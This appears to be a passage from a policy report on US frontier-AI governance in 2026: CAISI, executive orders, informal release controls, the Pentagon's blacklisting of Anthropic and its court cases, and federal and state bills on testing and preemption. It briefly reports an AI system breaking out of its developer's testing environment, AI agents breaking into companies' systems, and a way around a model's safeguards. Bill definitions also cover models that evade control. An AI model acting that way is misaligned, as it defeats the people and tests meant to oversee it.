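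| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by a House committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Never introduced as a single bill |

The $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government computer systems. The loan adds about $5 million a year to CAISI's budget for two years.

UK AISI has far more funding and staff than CAISI. AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from the loan, since they imply similar British budgets of roughly $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

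The difference may already show in the results. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

### The bill to make it permanent

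Members of both parties have been trying since 2024 to establish the office in law. That September, the House Science Committee approved a bill to create a center that would evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The committee's page on *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A similar Senate bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also passed committee. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but some Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

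The main House proposal is now the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced it in June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 later that month. The bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore its old initials.

House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text drafted for introduction, would make several changes:

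- **Duties:** the center would have to assess frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and could run classified tests as well as unclassified ones.
- **Access to decisions:** the White House would have to include the director in any process it convened among agencies on AI policy.
- **Experts:** the commerce secretary could hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal federal pay rules.
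- **Confidentiality:** the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity.
- **Limits:** testing agreements would remain voluntary, and the center would gain no power to make or enforce rules.

The law would expire five years after it took effect. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would last until December 2031, nearly three years into the next president's term. It would protect the office through one change of president, but would lapse during the new president's term unless Congress renewed it.

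Transformer argues that codifying CAISI would help insulate it from political influence, but the drafted text would do so only partly. A president could no longer abolish the center by instruction, and the seat in White House discussions would address one of its main weaknesses. But the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the White House could repeat what it did to Burns. The text also allows the director to publish assessments but doesn't require it, so the administration could impose another halt like the one in June. To protect the center's independence as well as its existence, Congress would need to change those two provisions.

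The main dispute in committee was over money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the authorization from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but worried about delaying the bill. Transformer explains that a House rule capped the bill at $20 million. House Republicans' latest proposal returns to $100 million, according to Vedomosti, though Congress would still have to appropriate either amount.

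H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte said at the time that the House might combine it with other AI bills and vote on the package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there was no public sign of a vote. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before January 3, 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

H.R. 9363 could also pass as part of the defense bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that either version included H.R. 9363, though negotiators could still add it to the final text. Cruz has more influence than he had in 2024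 because he now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, but he loses the chair in January.

According to Transformer, lawmakers have also discussed a bigger change, moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business may conflict with testing companies' products. Congress could also strengthen federal testing but give CAISI little part in it. A bipartisan bill introduced on November 10 would require reviews of the most powerful models but assign them to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

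### Why it survived

One explanation is that both parties value testing. When the office was renamed in 2025, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the office's core mission had continued because lawmakers, companies and the public supported it. The unanimous committee vote a year later also supports this explanation. So does Kratsios's statement to Congress in January 2026 that codifying CAISI was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, though he wanted the office to concentrate on standards.

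Others could reasonably conclude that little of the original testing office survived. Its name changed twice, and Trump's officials rewrote its mission, dismissed a director and decided what it could publish. Congress also adjusted its proposals. H.R. 9363 no longer mentions "robustness, resilience, and safety" in its statement of purpose, and *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, presents the revised Senate bill as reflecting Trump's Action Plan and the "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI. The sponsors may simply have chosen wording that Trump would sign, but his priorities would still have shaped the bill.

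The office probably still exists because testing has support, but the president controls it and so determines much of what it does. Its staff and their methods were useful to both Biden and Trump, so neither had much reason to discard them, but neither had the same reason to protect its independence. This fits the theory that agencies often survive by changing their mission. However, the most damaging changes came more than a year after Trump took office, and they seem to have been caused more by his advisers' quarrel with Anthropic and the arrival of more dangerous models than by the handover from Biden.

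CAISI is also unusually easy for a president to keep because it costs little, helps with national security and can't force a company to do anything. An office that enforced Biden's reporting requirement might have ended when that requirement did.

No one can know what another president would have done with the institute after the incidents of 2026. Biden's NSM-25 had already given other agencies a part in testing for nuclear and cyber risks, so a Democrat might also have turned to the NSA. The institute has never had a statute, so its history can't show how much one would have protected it.

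## Reporting and court records: who made the decisions of 2026

The Trump administration changed its approach to frontier models several times in 2026, so a change of party can't explain the shifts. Press reports and court records suggest that the administration moved toward controlling releases because new models were much better at hacking. Advisers, executives and a quarrel with one company affected when it acted and against whom.

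### How order 14409 was made

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts what officials told reporters. David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, called Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", one official said. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

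Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Another unnamed source said Trump hates regulation. These accounts are compatible, since a president who already disliked regulation would have been easy to persuade. But they don't show whether he would have signed if Sacks hadn't called.

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg deny that they lobbied Trump. *How Three Phone Calls Killed America's AI Safety Order* (2026), published by the little-known website Intelligibberish, quotes Musk as saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign the order. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, its chief executive. Several outlets contradicted them, citing White House sources who did not speak on the record. The denials are on the record, but both men had reason to avoid blame for the cancellation.

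The documents are more reliable evidence than the calls. Axios (2026) published the draft a day after Trump rejected it, so anyone can compare it with the order he signed on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the two as nearly identical. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences:

- **Time for government access:** the draft allowed up to 90 days before a developer gave a model to other trusted partners, and the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14.
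- **The Commerce Department:** the draft told agencies to consult the director of NIST. The signed order routes that consultation through the commerce secretary.

The industry officials therefore got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut from the review. A shorter review addresses a complaint about speed but does much less about Sacks's reported fear of licensing, because the government could make a review of any length compulsory, and the draft already denied that it authorized licensing. The delay lasted 12 days, and Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over it but "lost the war".

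The cut also had a practical justification. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but weren't sure CAISI had the resources to review that many in 90 days. They also conceded that giving officials a say in choosing early users would let them pick winners.

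Others were pressing Trump to sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest his influence may explain why the order put the Treasury, which isn't a cybersecurity agency, in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to the president days before the planned ceremony. According to Gizmodo, they urged him to sign and asked for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that the group wanted mandatory testing. Trump eventually signed the order but kept testing voluntary.

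### Controlling releases by request

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary system, but the administration was already controlling access to models case by case. The law firm Jones Walker reports that on April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

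Two weeks later, officials limited OpenAI's June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each of which they had to approve. OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month, including at White House meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect these restrictions.

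The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* summarizes a report by The Information on how this happened. The push for a phased release came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Apparently no single office could confirm that the company had done enough.

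Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that officials were worried about cyberattacks on public and military infrastructure, and about hostile governments getting the model. OpenAI replied that the strongest version was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders had little independent evidence to judge who was right.

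OpenAI's public and private accounts differ on how much control the government had. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. But Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Order 14409 lets officials and a developer choose early users together only if the developer agrees to take part.

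OpenAI could probably have refused, though at some risk. Lutnick's department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw models, although authorities had reportedly not objected to their planned release. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. The company said it cooperated because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. It also said the process should not become the long-term default.

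*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report that the administration was using a program called Gold Eagle to dictate which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called participation voluntary.

A later president can end informal control simply by no longer asking, since there is no order to revoke. Courts have little to review if the companies comply. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that abandoning the order would leave the government making deals through back channels, with no stable rules. Trump signed the order, but 24 days later officials were still settling the terms of the GPT-5.6 release case by case.

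### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the courts

The dispute with Anthropic did reach the courts, which required the government to state its reasons. It began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists three steps that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took on February 27 and March 3, after talks failed. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

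The government normally reserves that designation for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defends its use in this case in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argues that because many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, a model whose terms forbid weapons development puts the supply chain at risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. These arguments give the Pentagon good reasons to buy a different model, but they do little to justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

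Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: for Anthropic | April 8: designation stays in force |
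| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Does the law require a bad motive by the supplier? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's free speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described the government's record as "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found "unlawful retaliation". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which had spoken openly about the dispute.

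The D.C. Circuit applied a test that was easier for the government to meet. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges required only that Hegseth's finding be reasonable, and read ambiguous parts of the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. They pointed to one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

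Some of the evidence did not fully support that fear. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. On its own, that reasoning would apply to almost any company that updates its software.

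The judges didn't divide strictly by party. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. But George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials who want the court to reconsider. They served in administrations of both parties, although the five whom MeriTalk names held their listed posts under Obama or Biden. They point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding meant to justify it. The military also kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This may mean that officials didn't really consider the models dangerous, or only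 that they couldn't replace them in the middle of a war.

The case is so far weak evidence that judges restrain a president on AI. Moe and Howell expected courts to side with presidents most of the time, particularly on national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the harm to "a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court left the second designation in force for more than six months, from Hegseth's finding to the final ruling. Lin did show that a court can reject a national security claim after examining the evidence. But the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

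On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The court had announced no decision by early December.

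### From Sacks to Clayton

Trump chose Sacks as his AI and crypto czar in December 2024. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suited it. He stepped down in early 2026 and became co-chair of the president's science advisory council. He no longer ran AI policy when he called Trump in May, so access to the president evidently mattered more than the czar's job.

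By September, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, and Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR interpreted the remark as support for a slowdown. The remark is also consistent with his earlier opposition to government review, because it leaves the decision to the companies.

After Sacks stepped down, several officials shared his former influence. Bessent shaped the June order, while Lutnick and two White House offices pressed OpenAI over GPT-5.6. On October 4, Trump gave the coordinating job to Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence in August. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. In September he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in development because other countries would carry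 on.

Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders include Michael, who was still defending the blacklisting of Anthropic on television in November, but not Bessent, Lutnick or the heads of the two offices that dealt with OpenAI.

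Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes the group's charter, citing the Wall Street Journal. The group will review the risks of AI and how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", meaning without new laws. Clayton said the report, due in 120 days, would also recommend what role the government should play. If the 120 days started with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, four weeks after Democrats take control of Congress.

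The Justice Department has since created its own task force to work with Clayton's. The new task force's aims include prosecuting foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Clayton's appointment has therefore changed who coordinates policy more than it has changed the policy's stated aims.

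### Which explanation fits each change

The table sets the main decisions beside the events around them. The last column gives the explanation that best fits the public evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Advisers and lobbying | Models, incidents and public pressure | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 to March 3 | Trump and Hegseth blacklist Anthropic | Pentagon leaders drive the decision | Contract talks fail; Anthropic speaks out | Quarrel with one company |
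| April 30 | Administration blocks wider access to Mythos | Sacks leaves his post by May | Anthropic presents Claude Mythos Preview in early April | New model |
| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing | Sacks calls him that morning | Bannon's group wants more oversight | Personal access |
| June 2 | Trump signs order 14409 | Bessent's faction wants it; industry wants a shorter review | Concern about Mythos continues | New model; lobbying for the 30 days |
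| June 12 | Commerce Department cuts off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models | Amazon's chief executive reportedly warns the White House | Anthropic releases Fable 5; officials learn of a way around its safeguards | New model and personal access |
| June 26 | Government limits the GPT-5.6 launch | Two White House offices and Lutnick press OpenAI | OpenAI has a stronger model ready | New model |
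| September 29 | Six companies sign the accord | Executives meet Trump | AI agents have broken into companies' systems over the summer; researchers warn of disaster | Incidents and public pressure |
| September 29 | Trump renames AI | None known | None that required it | Trump's own preference |
| October 4 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Clayton becomes AI czar | The same alarm, a month before the election | Probably public pressure |

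Much of this account comes from fewer independent sources than there are news stories. The Decoder and Kundu both drew on The Information for the GPT-5.6 talks, and Constantin drew on CNBC. Anonymous officials may also have motives for what they tell reporters. For example, someone who wanted Trump to sign the May draft would have had good reason to blame Sacks for its failure, whether or not his call was decisive. The best-supported entries are those backed by public documents, such as the two versions of the order, the court rulings and OpenAI's announcement.

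The sequence of events can't prove what caused them. Mythos came eight weeks before order 14409, but Trump's July 2025 Action Plan had already proposed testing models for hacking ability, so the administration might have written a similar order anyway. The September accord borrows its design from financial auditing, and Clayton once ran the agency that oversees auditors, but that isn't evidence that he wrote the accord.

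### Personal access or new facts?

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that policy depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". In *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) similarly describes the administration's moves up to June as "ad hoc and wild swings". He also quotes analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who took the more charitable view that the administration was trying to keep its deregulatory approach while dealing with new dangers from models such as Mythos.

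From April to July, nearly every known decision tightened the government's control over frontier models, although different officials were behind them. The main exception was the cancellation of the signing, which Trump reversed within two weeks. Policy should have swung back and forth if Trump had simply followed the last person he talked to, so the pattern better fits a government reacting to more dangerous models. The September accord fits that explanation less well, because it leaves the checking to companies and their auditors.

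New facts don't explain as well why the administration treated companies and countries so differently. It made Anthropic withdraw models that were already on sale but let OpenAI start with a limited launch. Hostility to Anthropic may be the reason, but a gradual launch was also easier for OpenAI because its model hadn't yet been released. Axios took the limits on OpenAI as a sign that the government was no longer singling Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the June order to Anthropic "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on chips for China while cutting allies off from American models.

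A president from either party would have had to respond to Mythos, and might also have restricted it. But the blacklisting of Anthropic, the canceled ceremony and the calls to Altman depended much more on the people around Trump. Clayton's report will help test the two views. Published criteria that apply to every developer would suggest the administration is learning from the past year. If it keeps approving customers by private request, companies will still depend on whom they know in the White House.

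## Votes and bills in Congress and the states

Many other Republicans who have had to vote or govern disagree with Trump on AI. In 2025, most Republican governors opposed a ban on state AI laws that his advisers supported, and Republican senators helped remove it. In November 2026, the Republican speaker of the House backed tighter limits on chip sales to China than Trump had set. The parties differ most clearly over discrimination, while Republicans disagree among themselves about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

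### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The bill did not replace the state laws with federal rules.

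The House passed the bill 215 to 214, with support from nearly all Republicans and opposition from every Democrat who voted. The vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, since members were mainly voting on taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium clause and would have opposed the bill because of it.

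Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes matters unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a version with him that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and personal likeness, but only if they didn't burden AI too heavily.

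Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 to 1 on July 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

Opponents had different reasons. Democrats objected to canceling consumer protections without replacing them. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass protections for children and artists first, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, distrusted the technology companies that stood to benefit. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists state lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates among the opponents.

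The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Cruz voted to remove it, although he had written the Senate version and still wanted a federal standard. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. With 53 Republicans in the Senate and every Democrat opposed, four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. The vote shows that Republican leaders couldn't keep enough of their party's votes, but it doesn't show how many Republican senators objected to the moratorium.

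Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again promoting language to block states from enforcing AI laws, within months of their previous attempt. Congress left the language out of that year's defense bill.

### Order 14365

Trump signed order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after both attempts in Congress had failed. Its main instructions were:

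- **Lawsuits:** the attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- **Money:** states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of BEAD, a $42 billion federal broadband program. The condition applied to money not needed for building the networks.
- **A list of targets:** the Commerce Department had to identify state laws that conflicted with federal policy.
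- **Legislation:** White House officials had to propose a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

None of this cancels a state law. Under the Constitution, a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and an agency rule made under a statute can too, but an executive order alone can't. The task force can argue in court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute, but Congress has passed no general AI statute. It can also argue that a state is unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states. The funding condition has a similar weakness, because conditions on federal grants to states generally have to come from Congress.

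Colorado was the first target. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the new version on May 14. It relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements.

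The lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat from the original act that was already under way, though the administration could call the result a victory. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the act, and legislators had already postponed it once.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Trump had dismissed the commission's Democrats in 2025, so the vote isn't evidence of agreement between the parties. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts can disagree. EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

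By the end of November 2026, no court had endorsed either the task force's theory or the FTC's. The law firm Lathrop GPM told clients in June that state laws would remain enforceable until courts ruled or Congress acted. A future president could revoke the order and drop the lawsuits, but that wouldn't restore Colorado's original act. A state that weakens its law under federal pressure has to pass a new one to undo the change.

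### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department. A developer that released such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers including loss of control, then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options up to nationalization.

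This goes well beyond Biden's reporting requirement and Trump's voluntary testing. It also comes close to the licensing system that order 14409 disclaims, because a developer would have to comply before releasing a model.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, favors light regulation, and there has been no public sign of a floor vote. Its sponsors have worked together on AI since 2023. Their partnership shows that a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat can agree on compulsory testing, but not how many of their colleagues would join them.

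### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader House draft on June 4, 2026. They argued that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft offered the industry relief from some state laws in return for federal duties on the largest developers.

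Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a frontier model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing such risks and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. Employees who lost their jobs after reporting violations could be reinstated with double back pay.

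The auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $50 billion in benefits and a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass on this simple calculation. At a 6 percent chance, the expected loss would be $60 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such chances that precisely, so much would depend on the auditor's judgment.

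The preemption clause barred states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States could regulate how people use AI after its release, and general laws on privacy or civil rights would still apply. A state could not require safety tests before release, but it could ban chatbots that encourage self-harm.

The bargain was uneven because the preemption clause covered all AI models, while the main federal duties covered only a few large developers. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the clause would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm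 than good. The preemption and the audit requirement would both expire after three years, so unless Congress renewed them, states would regain their powers just as federal audits stopped.

The draft quickly drew opposition from House Democrats' commission on AI, which said it couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for AI protections into a maximum. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze on state laws, warning that companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court.

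The draft also faced a procedural problem. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Most of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

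LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the bill, which they introduced on July 23. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, linked it to that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said in a statement posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors".

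| Provision | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Energy Department | Licensed private auditors | Private auditors; continuous assessment for the very largest developers |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, if the developer doesn't comply | No emergency power | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Effect on state laws | None | Blocks laws on developing models for three years | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas |
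| Progress by early December 2026 | No floor vote | Divided into separate bills | In committee |

The FRONTIER Act would impose heavier duties on developers that spend more, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also write a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those that had spent at least $10 billion would need an outside organization to assess their safety continuously. A developer would also have to meet a revenue test to fall into either of the last two groups.

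The bill's biggest change from the June draft is an emergency power. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings, last up to 90 days and be renewable only on a new finding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) extends these orders to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

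Under the bill, an order from the commerce secretary would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have made the informal controls of June 2026 harder to impose, though the Commerce Department could have argued that its order to Anthropic concerned foreign access instead. The bill would still leave a great deal to the president, because the secretary would decide alone whether to issue an order and the president can dismiss the secretary. An administration that doubted the danger could choose never to use the power.

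The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the draft. It would stop states from adding requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That still covers the core of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but there was no public sign of a committee vote by early December.

Trahan has since started rewriting the bill. Her November 19 outline would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't signed on, and Trahan might proceed without him. Letting states keep these laws would meet one of her own party's main objections, but it would remove much of what industry hoped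 to get in exchange for audits.

### The argument over preemption

The best argument for a single national law is that AI companies rarely build a separate model for each state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a law passed in Colorado, California, Florida or New York could in effect become a national rule that people elsewhere had no vote on. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, adds that state laws can contradict one another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they could use to do it.

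CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12 percent. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about productivity, so it is much weaker evidence than the examples of contradictory laws.

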